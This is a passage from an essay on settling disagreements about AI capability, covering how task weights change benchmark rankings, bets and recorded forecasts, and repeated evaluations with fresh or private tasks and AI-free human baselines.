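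The choice of weights can also change which system ranks first. Later that month, Kan and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on GDPx but considered it bad at software engineering. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 first and Astra second on an index that weights office work, coding, science and general questions equally. The two rankings also use different tasks, so the weights may not be the only reason they differ.

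A simpler example shows the effect of weights alone. In July, OpenAI published scores for GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 52.7% on long professional workflows and 64.6% on software problems, while Claude Fable 5 scored 40.5% and 80%. In a hypothetical company where these scores apply, six office professionals and four programmers all work the same hours. Each programmer earns twice as much as an office professional. All four programmers use AI, but only one office professional does. The company's largest client mostly pays for office work.

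| What the weights follow | Office work | Software | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | 60% | 40% | 57.5% | 56.3% |
| Wages | 43% | 57% | 59.5% | 63.1% |
| Number of AI users | 20% | 80% | 62.2% | 72.1% |
| Importance to the largest client | 90% | 10% | 53.9% | 44.5% |

Sol ranks higher if the company weights tasks by hours, and Fable ranks higher if it weights them by wages. The ranking changes when office work makes up about 56% of the total weight. People at this company can therefore agree on every test result and still disagree about which model to buy.

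No mix of tasks is neutral, as the objection says, but publishing the weights lets people argue about how much each kind of work should count rather than about how good AI is in general. They can settle some of that by looking up hours or wages. Strategic importance is harder to settle, because someone who gives AI research 90% of the weight is usually predicting that it will speed up everything else. The *AI 2027* team disagrees with Narayanan and Kapoor about that prediction, among other things. A table of success rates won't resolve this disagreement, though it would show both sides that they have it.

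Published weights also won't help if the task types are too broad. If AI writes new programs well but works poorly on old ones, a single figure for software will mislead a bank whose systems date from the 1980s. People should state their weights before they see the results, or they may choose weights that support what they already believed.

### Bets and recorded forecasts

Bets are an easier kind of shared evidence to produce. The doubter from earlier gave a 10% chance that AI would be able to do most office work within five years, and the enthusiast gave 50%. The enthusiast could pay the doubter $30 now for a promise of $100 if it happens. The enthusiast expects to gain $20 (0.5 × 100 − 30), and so does the doubter (30 − 0.1 × 100).

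Betting may help mainly by making the two sides agree in advance on exactly what would count as winning. If they had bet on whether GPT-6 Astra would score above 90% on ARC-AGI-3 without specifying the test setup, both could have claimed victory.

One bet also provides limited evidence. If the enthusiast gives AI a 50% chance of being able to do most office work in five years and the doubter gives it 10%, success would favour the enthusiast's view by 5 to 1 (50% ÷ 10%). Failure would favour the doubter's by only 1.8 to 1 (90% ÷ 50%), so an enthusiast who loses can reasonably remain fairly enthusiastic.

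Bets work worst for the largest claims. Nobody could collect on a bet that humans will go extinct. If economic growth reaches 30% a year, both bettors will probably be much richer and care less about $100, so the enthusiast would want better odds than their beliefs alone justify. People also prefer to bet on events that are easy to verify, which reintroduces the bias towards checkable tasks.

Recording forecasts before the results are in avoids the problems with money and stops people from remembering their predictions as better than they were. Most of the questions from the 2023 collaboration on AI risk will have answers in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute hopes the answers will show which side forecasts AI better over several years, but leaves open how much success by 2030 should make people trust that side's forecasts for 2100. It also suggests looking for events that would greatly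 change one side's mind, even if unlikely. Such events received low crux scores.

Before participants in the swap experiment see any results, the researchers could also record what each person says they would conclude if AI succeeded at 50%, 70% or 90% of the common sample. A sceptic who has written that 90% would double their forecast can't easily dismiss that result later as meaningless. Comparing the answers with participants' actual reactions would also show how well people predict their own reactions.

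### Repeating the test when people rely on AI

AI systems change so quickly that one common sample would soon be out of date, so the organisers would need to repeat it, perhaps every six months. Each round should use newly drawn tasks, because developers might train on old ones. But new tasks make progress harder to measure. If the success rate rose from 70% to 75% between two rounds of 320 tasks, the margin of error on that rise would be about 7 points, so the rise could be due to chance. Running the previous round's system on the new tasks would show whether the AI had improved or the tasks had become easier.

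Keeping tasks secret also helps keep models from being trained on them, and Artificial Analysis now bases 60% of its index on tests with private questions or answers. But a sceptic can't check a secret test, so the organisers could publish each round's tasks once the round is over, or let both sides appoint someone to inspect them beforehand.

People's reliance on AI also makes it hard to measure how much AI helps, because any estimate requires somebody to work without it. Developers in METR's second trial withheld tasks they didn't want to do without AI. Some were also less likely to finish the tasks they did submit if they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of those. METR is considering shorter, more intensive trials with higher pay. It could also give everyone the same fixed tasks, which would prevent withholding, but the tasks would not be the developers' own work. Another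 option is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, but METR expects that even more enthusiasts would then refuse to take part.

The swap experiment avoids this problem because participants only watch AI and can keep using it at work. The common sample only partly avoids it, because its graders compare AI with people, and as AI use spreads, organisers will find it harder to be sure that a professional worked without AI. They could pay professionals to work under supervision, or use work finished before 2022, provided it was never published where AI could train on it.

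To measure how fast AI is improving, researchers may not need anyone to work without it. For each task, they could randomly assign people either the newest system or last year's, then compare the results. Developers who would refuse to give up AI altogether might accept an older version for an afternoon, though probably not for the 20-hour tasks they care about most.
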